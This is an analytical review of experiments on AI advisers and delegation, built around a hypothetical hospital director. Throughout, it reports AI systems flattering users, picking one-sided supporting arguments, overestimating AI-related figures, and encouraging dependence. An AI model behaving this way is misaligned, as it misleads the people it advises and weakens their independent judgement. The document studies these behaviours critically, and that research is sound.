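Most of the difference in confidence comes from people losing confidence when they saw random numbers. The ordinary chatbot raised confidence by only about five points out of 100. Batista and Griffiths also had no group that worked without a chatbot, so they can't show whether the ordinary one made people worse at the game than working alone. Dropout also differed between groups, with about 16% of the random-number group giving no final confidence rating, compared with about 2% of the group whose sequences fitted their guesses.

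These results look more worrying than Conlon and Schwardmann's partly because the studies used different comparisons. In the number game, the ordinary chatbot did badly compared with unbiased evidence, while Conlon and Schwardmann found that it helped compared with no conversation at all. The tasks also differed, because every new sequence in the number game came from the chatbot, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's participants already had a full description of the decision and heard some opposing arguments.

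The director's situation has elements of both. She has her own wards' records, which don't depend on what she tells the adviser. But she may rely on the adviser to learn how the staffing system has worked at other hospitals. Suppose it has worked well at eight of ten. If she sounds worried, a sycophantic adviser might describe the two failures in detail. She could then take them as typical and become surer that refusing is right. A keen director might instead hear about two of the successes. Both accounts would be accurate, but neither director would learn the success rate.

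### Selected arguments and praise

A sycophantic adviser's choice of arguments seems to matter more than its praise. When Conlon and Schwardmann compared three measures of sycophancy, the share of supporting arguments best predicted how a conversation affected choices, and flattering language was the worst predictor. In Batista and Griffiths' game, the chatbot told to praise people was no worse than the ordinary one at helping them find the rule, and possibly somewhat better.

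Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, looked for the same distinction in spoken conversations. They asked 616 people in the UK to rate, on a scale from 0 to 10, whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Most then talked with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a comparison group recorded a short statement of their views. The researchers gave the model no position in one version of the conversation, told it to maintain that feminism had gone too far in another, and told it to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough in the third. They did not tell it to persuade anyone.

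Frantzi and colleagues counted a conversation as sycophantic if the model reinforced the person's opinion or softened its disagreement so much that the opinion went effectively unchallenged. Nearly all the conversations met this definition, and sycophancy was not associated with whether people changed their minds. This is weak evidence that sycophancy has no effect, because there were so few non-sycophantic conversations for comparison.

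Their results on the direction of opinion change are more informative. People moved towards whichever position the model had been given, and they moved in a pro-feminist direction even when it had been given none. So a model can be agreeable in manner while its replies move people away from their opinions.

An adviser might likewise call the reluctant director's caution sensible in every reply and still present arguments that gradually move her towards signing. She would probably remember being supported. To find out whether the conversation had reinforced her refusal, she would have to ignore the compliments and count the arguments on each side.

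### Attitudes to automation

Conlon and Schwardmann had no task about delegating to AI. Their closest task was a hypothetical choice about how much extra to pay to lease a hybrid car, and the arguments they listed included distrust of newer technology. That choice doesn't involve delegation, because a person still drives the car. Conlon and Schwardmann also warn that sycophancy may have stronger effects when a decision involves someone's identity or ego. Staffing decisions could well be like this for a director who trained as a nurse and regards professional judgement as part of good care.

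Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, came closer to the subject by studying conversations about driverless cars, which take over decisions, such as when to brake or change lanes, as well as tasks. They picked the topic after a preliminary survey in which 45% of people viewed it positively and 40% negatively. Opinion was more evenly split than on the other topics they considered, including AI in healthcare, which 60% viewed negatively.

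In the main experiment, 224 people each talked to one of four chatbots built on GPT-4o. Two adapted to the user by opening with a balanced overview, asking for the person's view and then taking that side, stressing only the benefits when talking to supporters and only the risks when talking to sceptics. The other two kept presenting both sides whatever the person said. One chatbot of each kind complimented the user heavily, and the other kept a neutral, professional tone. In Sun and Wang's example of the problem, a sceptic calls driverless cars risky and the chatbot praises the sceptic for being wise and prudent.

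The conversations did not measurably change average attitudes to driverless cars. Sun and Wang then counted how many people who had started with a positive or negative view held it at least as strongly afterwards. With the adaptive chatbots, 67.9% did so when the tone was complimentary and 72.9% when it was neutral. With the balanced chatbots, the figures were 60.4% and 57.1%.

This pattern only loosely fits the first premise. People who didn't move at all count towards these rates, so a high rate doesn't mean that many people became more extreme. Sun and Wang also report that the average change was slightly smaller with the adaptive chatbots (0.34 and 0.40 points on a seven-point scale) than with the balanced ones (0.45 points each). Agreement may have mostly kept people where they were, much as the more sycophantic chatbot did in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment.

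The difference in rates could also be due to chance. When the two tones are pooled, the rate is about 70% for the adaptive chatbots and 59% for the balanced ones. Each pair of groups had at most about 112 people, so the margin of error on that gap is around 12 points, roughly as large as the gap. Sun and Wang treat the analysis as exploratory, and they had no group that formed its views without a chatbot.

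Approving of driverless cars is also different from letting one drive you. Participants rated whether introducing such cars would be good or harmful, wise or foolish, but they didn't have to ride in one. The director could think that automated staffing is the future of hospitals and still refuse this supplier, or dislike the idea and sign because her budget leaves her no choice.

If these results carried over to her, an adviser that repeated her doubts would make her somewhat more likely to keep them through the conversation. An adviser that kept giving both sides would be somewhat more likely to weaken them. But Sun and Wang instructed their chatbots to side with sceptics, so the experiment can't show that a model would do this for AI sceptics without being told to. They also don't report the rates separately for supporters and sceptics. A chatbot that kept supporters from changing their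 minds while sceptics moved towards approval could have produced the same figures.

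## Do AI models favour AI whatever the user wants?

Even if advisers agree equally with principals who are keen to delegate and those who are reluctant, they could still promote delegation by favouring AI whatever the principal wants. In the small model, this would be a directional bias b above zero.

A push like this wouldn't be sycophancy, because it wouldn't depend on what the user believes or wants. An adviser biased towards AI would try to talk the reluctant hospital director out of her doubts about dropping the nurse's sign-off, which might well irritate her. It would encourage the keen director, just as a sycophantic adviser would.

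She can't tell the two apart from her own conversation, because the difference is in what the adviser would have told someone who hoped for the opposite. The tone won't help her either, since GPT-4o shifted people's opinions in Frantzi and colleagues' experiment while staying agreeable. She could start a second conversation and pose as a sceptic, but if the adviser still recommended the system, that might be because good evidence supports it.

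Researchers can test whether a model favours AI by asking it the same question many times without hinting at the answer they hope for, so that sycophancy is unlikely to explain the results. If they also have records of the right answer, they can check whether a preference for AI reflects bias or good evidence.

### Prominence and overestimation

Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They first asked the models 100 open questions, each requesting a ranked list of five recommendations. A typical question was "Name the five strongest investment sectors these days." AI appeared in about 75% of the lists, and its average rank when it appeared was 1.2.

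This result shows that AI is prominent in the models' advice, but it doesn't show bias. There is no official list of the five best investment sectors, and AI may deserve its place. Every question asked for the top, best or most promising options at the moment, and Trabelsi and colleagues cite concurrent work which found that such wording makes models recommend AI more often.

An earlier version of their paper gives another reason to be careful. It compared the internal representations of 14 academic fields in 12 openly available models. "Artificial Intelligence" was on average closest to phrases like "The leading academic discipline", but also to phrases like "The most disappointing academic discipline". AI seems to come up readily in these models whether the context is flattering or not. (Trabelsi and colleagues warn that this kind of closeness is not a calibrated measure of meaning.)

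Their other two experiments used tasks with correct answers. In one, the models estimated salaries for real jobs in US Department of Labor records. They overestimated pay for AI jobs by 7.5 percentage points more than for closely matched jobs outside AI. Trabelsi and colleagues then changed only a job's title, to an AI-related one, which raised the predicted salary by 10.2%. AI jobs in the matched records did pay more, but only by 2.7%. After allowing for that difference, the new title still raised predictions by about 7% (1.102 / 1.027).

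That excess is evidence of bias because the comparison already accounts for the real pay premium. The comparison is an imperfect test of the word "AI", though, because the researchers had to swap whole job titles, and a new title can carry other information about a job.

In the other experiment, the models estimated how many students completed particular university programmes. Relative to the true numbers, their estimates were 28% higher for AI programmes than for neighbouring computing programmes (margin of error 13% to 46%). The gap was about 15% among programmes with a record for the previous year. Of the three years in the data, only 2024 gave a statistically clear result on its own. All 11 models overestimated AI more in both experiments, although Trabelsi and colleagues caution against counting them as 11 independent confirmations.

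### AI as an investment and AI as a decision-maker

Recommending AI as a career or an investment is different from recommending that people hand decisions to AI. A student who follows advice to study machine learning may spend her career checking what AI systems do. A hospital's pension fund could hold shares in a chip maker while a senior nurse approves every staffing plan.

The results could still affect the director indirectly. If she asks for the five best ways to cut overtime this year, a model might rank an AI system above hiring two more nurses. If she asks how much the supplier's system would save, the model might overestimate the savings because the system is labelled as AI, as models did with salaries. Suppose the system would save £500,000 a year and cost £520,000. An estimate 7% too high would put the savings at £535,000, making a £20,000 loss look like a £15,000 gain. These figures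 are invented, and Trabelsi and colleagues didn't test forecasts of savings or whether biased estimates change what people decide.

Buying the software would also mainly mean delegating a task. An inflated estimate of savings is not direct evidence about whether the nurse should keep her sign-off, though it could make keeping her look more expensive.

The director might also ask the adviser to compare a plan written by a nurse with one written by the software. Trabelsi and colleagues cite earlier work by Laurito, Kulveit and colleagues, which found that language models favour text written by language models. Such a bias could count against the nurse's plan even if the adviser were neutral about who should be in charge.

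### Choosing between an algorithm and a human expert

Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, came closer to testing delegation by asking models who should do a job. They adapted two well-known experiments on people, who often distrust algorithms even when the algorithms perform better.

In mid-2024, Bo and colleagues asked eight models to rate, from 1 to 100, how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, ranging from diagnosing disease to recommending music. The models received no information about past performance. Every model rated the human experts higher on average, by between 5 and 31 points. The gap widened when the researchers called the algorithm an "LLM agent" and narrowed when they called it an expert algorithm.

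The second experiment did supply past performance. For six tasks, such as predicting heart disease or reoffending, each model saw ten predictions by a human expert, ten by an algorithm and the actual outcomes. One of the two was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The model then had to bet $100 on one of them for the next case. Since the human was the better predictor in half of the trials, an unbiased model would have bet on each about equally often. The models chose the algorithm about 70% of the time when predicting reoffending or students' performance. On heart disease, where the preference was weakest, they chose it 53% of the time and the cardiologist 35%, and made no choice in the rest.

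The 2024 models rated human experts higher but bet on algorithms. When Bo and colleagues relabelled both predictors as algorithms, the models showed no consistent preference, which suggests that the labels caused the bias.

They repeated both experiments in January 2026 with six newer models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 families. The average gap in trust ratings was close to zero, and only GPT-5 showed a statistically clear gap, which favoured algorithms. But when the two ratings differed, all six models rated the algorithm higher more often than chance would explain.

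The newer models were also much better at identifying the stronger predictor. The table shows approximate chances of betting correctly on a typical task, converted from Bo and colleagues' regression estimates.

| Models | Correct when the human was better | Correct when the algorithm was better |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, smaller | 31% | 78% |
| 2024, larger | 68% | 97% |
| 2026, smaller | 93% | 98% |
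| 2026, larger | 96% | over 99% |

A preference for algorithms remains in the 2026 rows, but it is small and could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

If the director gave a recent model the past forecasts of her nurses and of the software, it would probably pick whichever had done better. If she asked which to trust without giving it those records, it might lean slightly towards the software. The supplier's offer is closer to the second case, because the version without sign-off has no history on her wards. But trusting an algorithm's next prediction is a much smaller step than giving it authority that nobody on the ward can overrule.

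### Preferences for keeping people involved

Other research has found a push in the opposite direction. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) had seven models choose between opposing business strategies. One choice was between automation, which replaces workers with technology, and augmentation, which uses technology to extend what existing workers can do. The models consistently preferred augmentation.

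This preference was hard to shift. In more than 15,000 trials with ChatGPT, Romasanta and colleagues changed the order of the options, asked for pros and cons, and promised a reward for success. The share of answers favouring augmentation fell by less than 2% with each change. Describing the company in more detail moved answers by 11% on average across all seven strategic choices, sometimes towards the usual answer and sometimes away from it.

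At the hospital, the augmentation option resembles the current arrangement, in which software drafts the plan and a nurse corrects and signs it. So this push could encourage the director to delegate tasks but discourage delegating the decision. Both options involve adopting technology, so it isn't a push against AI. It may not be good advice either, as Romasanta and colleagues regard it as a bias because the models preferred the fashionable option whatever the company's circumstances.

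When allowed to answer freely, ChatGPT often recommended combining both strategies. For the director, that might mean dropping the sign-off on quiet wards and keeping it in intensive care. This compromise would lead her to delegate more than she wanted if she was reluctant, and less if she was keen.

### Preferences for leaving things alone

A model could also resist delegation simply because it favours doing nothing. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested for this preference with 218 moral dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a friend can put down a badly injured deer. The first version asks whether you will tell the friend to do it, and the second asks whether you will stop the friend from doing it. Someone who thinks the deer should die would answer yes to the first and no to the second. Answering no to both leaves the deer alive in the first version and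 dead in the second, so the only consistent preference is for not intervening.

Eight models answered no to both versions of a dilemma between 6% and 55% of the time. Lee and colleagues tested three of the model families in two sizes, and the larger model did this less often in each family. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, and it more often chose to intervene in both versions, doing so in 23% of the dilemmas.

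The average rate of about 30% is probably higher than it would be for ordinary questions, because Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas on which five ethical theories, each applied by a language model, gave conflicting answers. In random samples from their wider collection, the average was about 17%. Inaction also always meant answering "no" in this design, so a model that tends to say "no" would get the same score as one that tends to favour inaction. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even a change in presentation as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' answers.

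If the preference for inaction does carry over to advice on delegation, whether it favours delegating depends on the default, as it does with amplification. It would count against delegating at the hospital and in favour of it for the office manager whose AI agent is already on. The preference now mostly slows delegation, but it could start to keep it in place as more products arrive with AI switched on.

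### When the user's question supplies the push

Some advice that looks biased towards AI may only reflect what the user asked for. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four models six scenarios about companies adopting AI. In one, labour costs had fallen by an average of 15% at firms that adopted AI, but those firms might also have differed from the rest in size or industry. No scenario contained enough evidence to show that AI had caused the improvement.

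The models pointed out specific problems of this kind in 92% to 100% of their answers when asked to examine the data academically for cause and effect, but in only 7% to 18% when asked for advice to present at a management meeting. Part of that drop is unsurprising, because the academic request told them to think about causes.

Five of the six management requests presupposed going ahead with AI, for example by asking how to explain the benefits effectively. Only 1 of the 200 answers to these five included a specific caution about the evidence. The sixth request described a company that had adopted AI and asked "How should we judge this?", and 34 of the 40 answers to it included such a caution.

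If the models favoured AI whatever the user wanted, their warnings should have been weaker in both cases. The pattern looks more like sycophancy, or at least a readiness to help with whatever the user seems to have decided. But only one scenario posed an open question, and Okumura classified it separately after seeing the results. The experiment also had no requests from managers who wanted to reject AI. Nor did it test decisions unrelated to AI, such as a new office layout, about which the models might have been equally uncritical.

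The keen director could get much of the missing caution by asking for it. When Okumura followed the management requests with one sentence asking the models to reconsider from the perspective of causal relationships, between 73% and 100% of the answers identified specific problems. But a director who wants to sign has little reason to ask.

### Where a push towards AI might come from

Trabelsi and colleagues suggest several possible origins for the bias they found, though they did not test them. Models learn from public writing, which associates AI with growth and future value. Developers usually tell a model in its instructions that it is an AI assistant. Text written by models also enters the training data of later models, which could entrench the association.

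They also suggest that training on human approval may reward answers that sound ambitious. If raters happened to like optimism about AI, the training that makes models sycophantic could also make them favour AI whatever the user wants. This would be a kind of sycophancy towards the raters, but the hospital director would experience it as a bias towards AI.

In the earlier version of Trabelsi and colleagues' paper, four commercial models put AI in 88% of their lists, compared with 75% for 13 openly available ones, and their extra overestimation of AI salaries was more than twice as large. This is consistent with companies training their models to promote what they sell, but doesn't establish it, because the two groups also differ in capability and training, and many of the open models come from companies that sell AI too.

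Romasanta and colleagues also attribute a bias to training text, but one in the other direction. In the business writing that models learn from, "augmentation" suggests empowered workers, while "automation" sounds cold and oppressive. If both explanations are right, the adviser's bias could depend on whether the director describes the supplier's offer as adopting AI or as automating the nurse's judgement.

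### The likely sign of b

None of these experiments tested whether models say a human should give up a decision while varying only what the user wanted, so they don't directly estimate b for that question. For delegating tasks, b is probably slightly positive, because recent models readily bring up AI and overestimate some figures about it, and the augmentation they prefer still gives technology work to do.

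For handing over decisions, b could be positive or negative. Where a person decides now, models' preferences for augmentation and inaction suggest that b is slightly below zero, but newer models' tendency to rate algorithms above experts suggests a higher value. The evidence that models prefer inaction also comes mostly from small or older models, and the effect was weaker in larger ones. A reasonable guess is that b is near zero, though a modest push in either direction is plausible.

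The answer may change quickly. Bo and colleagues found that the models' trust ratings shifted from clearly favouring human experts to slightly favouring algorithms in about 18 months. If the director signs a three-year contract, the AI model she consults about renewing it could have a different bias from the model that helped her decide to sign.

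## Does being agreed with make people rely more on the AI adviser?

An adviser with no bias towards AI could still lead people to hand more decisions to AI if its agreement makes them rely on it more. *Reliance* means how far a person trusts an AI adviser, returns to it and follows its advice. Suppose the reluctant hospital director writes that she doesn't want to drop the nurse's sign-off, and the adviser praises her judgement and lists good reasons to refuse. She turns the supplier down and thinks well of the adviser, so the next week she asks it how to answer a union complaint, and later which ward to close for repairs. A year later, she has kept the nurse's sign-off but lets a chatbot make many of her daily decisions.

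The small model of advice leaves out any effect of agreement on reliance. It tracks only which way the principal leans on one question, and how strongly, and there the adviser only made her more reluctant. Her reliance on the adviser is separate, and agreement might raise it for keen and reluctant principals alike. If so, sycophancy would promote delegation even though the advice itself favoured neither side.

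### From trusting an adviser to letting it decide

For agreement to make people rely more on an AI adviser, it has to raise their trust in the adviser whatever view the adviser agrees with, even the view that AI shouldn't be trusted. That extra trust has to lead people to come back with more questions, and some of those who come back have to accept the adviser's answers in place of their own judgement.

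Trusting an adviser, consulting it and following its advice don't always go together. The director might trust the adviser but seldom need it. She might consult it daily and overrule half of what it proposes, or sign whatever it drafts without much trust because she has a meeting in four minutes. If she asks the adviser for an analysis that her deputy would otherwise have written, she delegates a task. She delegates a decision only when she stops judging the adviser's answer, even if she still signs it.

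A purely sycophantic adviser can't take over a decision when the user already has a firm view, because it only repeats that view. The risk lies in questions on which the user has no leaning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user asks the adviser 40 such questions a year and follows its answer on half of them, which is 20 decisions. If agreeable conversations about other matters raise that share to 60%, the user follows it on 24. Whatever tendencies the model has about money or staffing would then decide all 24.

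The argument is more doubtful when the subject is AI, because an AI adviser that praises the director for distrusting software also gives her a reason to distrust the adviser. Its agreement might raise her trust in it while the content of what it says lowers that trust.

### Trust after a single conversation

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) tested 11 models on thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The tests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Cheng and colleagues chose only posts where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them on average.

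The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. About 1,600 imagined being in a dilemma from the forum and read a reply, while 800 discussed a real conflict of their own in a live chat. One version of the AI endorsed what the person had done and the other disapproved. In the live chats, people the AI had agreed with rated themselves 13% more likely to return with similar questions. In the live chats and one of the reading experiments, agreement also raised trust in the AI's competence and integrity by 6% to 9%.

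People did not seem to notice that they were hearing a one-sided view. Participants rated the agreeing and disapproving versions as equally objective, according to Stanford's news article on the research, *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*. The director might therefore take praise for her caution as an independent assessment of it.

The experiments had no neutral version, partly because people often read neutral replies as quiet approval. Some of the 13% could therefore come from people disliking criticism rather than enjoying support. People also gave their ratings straight after the conversation, so these figures measure trust and intentions, not whether anyone used the AI again.

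People also trust human advisers more when those advisers agree with them. In one of the reading experiments, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply, although an AI had written all of them. Agreement still raised trust and the intention to return, and participants trusted the replies labelled as human more overall. So sycophancy helps an AI adviser gain on a human one only if the AI is more agreeable. The 49% figure suggests that it usually is, but the human answers in that comparison were crowdsourced from strangers online, who have little reason to please the person asking, unlike the director's deputy.

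These experiments all concerned people's own conduct in personal disputes. Sun and Wang's experiment on driverless cars, in which some chatbots took the user's side and others stayed balanced, comes closer to the director's case. According to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary, agreement without flattery increased trust in the chatbot but left attitudes to the cars largely unchanged, as the argument from reliance predicts. However, the sceptics in that experiment heard an AI system criticise automation, and the result averages supporters and sceptics together, so it can't show whether the sceptics' trust rose.

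### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed people for longer and included a neutral AI for comparison. The researchers assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. To make the neutral version, they ran its replies through the model again to remove any remaining validating language. Participants with an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks, about topics such as careers, habits and relationships.

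Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to take personal problems to their AI and to close friends and family. Those with the sycophantic AI still favoured people, but by 0.37 points less on a seven-point scale than those with the neutral AI, which is a small effect. It appeared early and lasted all three weeks, and the feeling of being understood by the AI grew from session to session. That feeling statistically accounted for more than half of the shift towards the AI, but greater certainty did not explain it.

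The participants with the sycophantic AI also reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than those with the neutral one. This is weak evidence that they let the AI decide, because the researchers had designed the topics around things the person was already doing or considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People who plan to follow advice that matches what they were going to do anyway haven't delegated the decision. Questions on which people had no leaning would be a better test.

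A shorter experiment by the same team, with 592 people, suggests why people with an AI adviser might consult other people less. After one conversation with the sycophantic AI, participants felt more strongly that they had talked the problem through enough. They also expected it to take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand. If the director reacted the same way, she might skip the conversation with her deputy, who knows that two of the senior nurses are about to retire. But the three-week experiment found no measurable drop in the time people spent with others.

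Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that these effects depended on how much someone trusted AI advice beforehand. This suggests that wariness offers the reluctant director little protection once they are using the adviser regularly. However, the participants were paid to keep talking to their AI, whereas a director who distrusts chatbots may stop after the first answer.

### How much agreement people want

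When Ibrahim and colleagues let another 500 people try all three versions without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

Conlon and Schwardmann got a different result in their experiment on economic and social decisions. After each chat, participants rated its usefulness and enjoyability from 1 to 5 and said whether they would like the same chatbot for a later conversation. The researchers honored that choice for a small share of participants, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly. The more sycophantic chatbot scored 0.07 points lower than the ordinary one on usefulness and 0.03 points lower on enjoyment. People were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, against an average of 65%, though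 this last difference could easily be chance.

These differences are tiny. Using GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o raised the share of people who wanted the same chatbot again by about five percentage points, so the choice of model mattered more than the extra sycophancy did.

The experiments seem less at odds once the systems they compared are side by side.

| | Less agreeable version | More agreeable version | Subject | Effect of the more agreeable version |
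|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Disapproves of what the user did | Endorses it | Personal conflicts | 13% higher rated likelihood of returning |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Gives several perspectives and takes no side | Supports the user's view | Personal dilemmas | Gap between AI and close others 0.37 points smaller |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary chatbot, which already favours the user's leaning | Also tries to make the user confident in that leaning | Economic and social decisions | 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again (uncertain) |

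All three results could be true if people like an adviser more as it moves from criticism to support, but only up to a certain level of support. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of validation that users like best. If so, ordinary products already agree with users enough to produce most of the increase in reliance, and companies would gain little by making them agree more.

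The subject of the conversation may also matter. Many of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks had money at stake or a correct answer, and the more sycophantic chatbot raised fewer opposing arguments, which people may have wanted. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, people who discussed a personal problem rated the sycophantic and neutral versions about equally for practical advice and new perspectives. People might accept flattery as long as they still get the information they need. But the experiments differed in both the subject and the chatbots they compared, so we can't separate the two explanations.

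Conlon and Schwardmann also asked people before each decision whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or save the conversation for a later task. People chose the AI more often for complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and less often for moral ones. A staffing plan is complex and parts of it have correct answers, so the director may return to an adviser mainly because it is good at the arithmetic.

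Participants who used AI tools at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings after talking to the ordinary chatbot than less frequent users did. Frequent users may defer more, or they may be better at getting useful objections out of a chatbot. Either way, their behaviour does not suggest that they return only to hear their own opinions.

### Deference in real conversations

Experiments with paid volunteers can't show how often people hand decisions to a chatbot in ordinary life. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for cases of this in 1.5 million conversations with the consumer version of Claude from one week in December 2025. Anthropic, which develops Claude, employed the two lead authors when they wrote the paper. Their co-authors Douglas and Duvenaud also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. An AI model rated the conversations to protect users'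 privacy.

Sharma and colleagues call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Transcripts seldom show a user's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for each kind of harm. A conversation has reality distortion potential if it could leave the user with false beliefs. It has value judgement distortion potential if she lets the AI make moral judgements for her, and action distortion potential if she lets it make decisions or take actions that depend on her values. They separately rated signs of dependency, such as finding it hard to function without the AI.

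Anthropic's summary of the research gives these approximate rates.

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |

Action distortion potential is the closest of these to letting an adviser decide. The severe level, which is rare, covers people who outsource many decisions across different parts of their lives. The moderate level covers people who regularly hand over significant but isolated decisions, and it occurred in nearly 1% of conversations. These ratings are rough, since over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

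Sycophancy explains only part of what Sharma and colleagues found. In conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation. In those where users handed over actions, it was a complete script, such as a ready-to-send message to a partner. Users usually asked for these scripts, with questions like "what should I do", and accepted the answer with little resistance. A candid adviser could receive the same requests, and Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but not sufficient.

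The trend over time is weak evidence for the same conclusion. Among conversations that users chose to rate, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic says that sycophantic behaviour was declining across its model generations, which would make sycophancy unlikely to be the main cause of the rise. But who sends ratings may have changed, or users may have become more comfortable raising personal subjects, and the researchers don't claim to know the cause.

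Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds. Approval was below average among people who seemed to have acted against their own values, but this is partly a result of the method, because the researchers used expressions of regret to help identify these cases. People who had apparently acted on false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably.

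Training on immediate approval may reward answers that encourage deference. Sharma and colleagues found that even a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. They add that high ratings for such replies could reflect a real wish to defer, in which case the adviser would be giving people what they want.

Their definition leaves out much of what could happen to the director. Deferring to an AI doesn't count as disempowerment if the resulting beliefs and actions suit the person, and neither does losing a skill she doesn't need to reach them. A director who got sound answers for a year and stopped forming her own view would therefore barely show up in these figures. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage* asked how many chatbots give good advice that slowly weakens the habit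 of deciding independently, and thought such cases might be the majority.

### From personal problems to running a hospital

In Anthropic's summary, about 9.5% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8% in the paper) had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 1.2% of conversations about business and finance. This suggests that people defer less, or at least less worryingly, when the subject is work. But the data cover only consumer accounts, so they miss organisations that have built Claude into their own systems. A manager who lets a chatbot choose between two suppliers may also look like someone getting technical help, which the researchers rated as harmless.

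Feeling understood explained much of the appeal of sycophantic AI in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment. It probably matters less when the director wants to know how many nurses to roster in January. She can compare the answer with last January's records, and her deputy and the board may question it. Agreement would have more influence on questions she finds lonely or contentious, such as whether she was right to overrule the nurses or how to confront a failing manager. Those questions resemble the disputes in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, and she may not want to show anyone else what she decides.

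Relying on an AI adviser might also make someone more willing to give AI formal authority. After a year of good experiences with the chatbot, the reluctant director might be more open to the supplier's offer. None of these experiments tested whether trust carries over from one to the other. It might not, because the chatbot and the staffing software are different products, and the chatbot has told her all year that she was right to refuse.

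The evidence supports a modest version of the argument from reliance. People probably ask an agreeable adviser somewhat more questions than a neutral or critical one, mostly about personal matters, but they may ask it no more than they ask the ordinary chatbots already on sale. It is much less certain that they then stop judging its answers, and this matters more for a hospital. If a director asks the adviser twice as many questions but still checks the replies, she has delegated some of her deputy's work while keeping all her own authority.

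## What the people who decide about delegation already want

An adviser that treats keen and reluctant people alike could still increase delegation overall if most of the people who decide are keen to delegate. In the small model, this happens whenever the gain is above 1.

The gains in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment were below 1, which weakens this argument regardless of what principals want. If principals' average leaning is 0.2, the ordinary chatbot, with a gain of about 0.8, would lower it to 0.16, and the more sycophantic one would leave it almost unchanged. So compared with no advice, ordinary chatbots would make a keen majority slightly less keen. The argument is stronger if the comparison is with a candid adviser. If the evidence were neutral and candid advice moved everyone halfway towards it, the average would fall to 0.1, so the ordinary chatbot would leave the group 0.06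 keener than candid advice would.

Executives often answer survey questions about "AI" in general, and an enthusiastic answer could mean that they want to buy AI, automate their staff's tasks, or hand over decisions they make themselves. The hospital director could double the software budget and have AI write every discharge letter, and still never let it decide which ward to close.

### What executives and employees expect

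*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful survey of people who run companies. It covered nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks ran the US, UK and German surveys and a university ran the Australian one, so the organisers had no AI products to sell. About 3,000 US employees also answered the same questions.

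Both groups estimated how AI would change productivity (sales per employee) and the number of jobs at their own firm over the next three years.

| | Productivity | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Executives, all four countries | +1.4% | −0.7% |
| US executives | +2.3% | −1.2% |
| US employees | +0.9% | +0.5% |

US executives expected more than twice the productivity gain from AI that US employees did, and they expected AI to remove jobs, while employees expected it to add them. If these forecasts reflect executives' leanings, executives, who have the power to delegate work to AI, are keener to do so than the employees whose work they would delegate.

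Most executives are less excited about AI than the averages suggest. About 60% expected AI to have no effect on productivity at their firm over the next three years, and 63% expected no effect on employment. Only 12% expected a productivity gain of more than 5%. In the UK data, however, executives at larger firms expected bigger gains and bigger job losses. One decision at a large firm can cover thousands of workers, so a keen minority could account for much of the delegation.

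What people expect from AI may also differ from what they want. An executive may expect AI to cut jobs and dread having to do it, and an employee may expect new jobs while disliking the software. Zillman (2026) reports in *CEOs are mandating that employees use AI. They’re hardly using it themselves* that Bloom has offered two explanations for the gap. One is that employees know the technology's limits and their bosses have fallen for the hype. The other, which he finds somewhat more convincing, is that employees don't see the full picture. He described an executive who had heard his staff discussing how AI might make their work more efficient and was privately wondering whether to get rid of an employee or reshape the whole division.

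If executives are right, a candid adviser would share some of their enthusiasm. If they have fallen for the hype, it would correct them.

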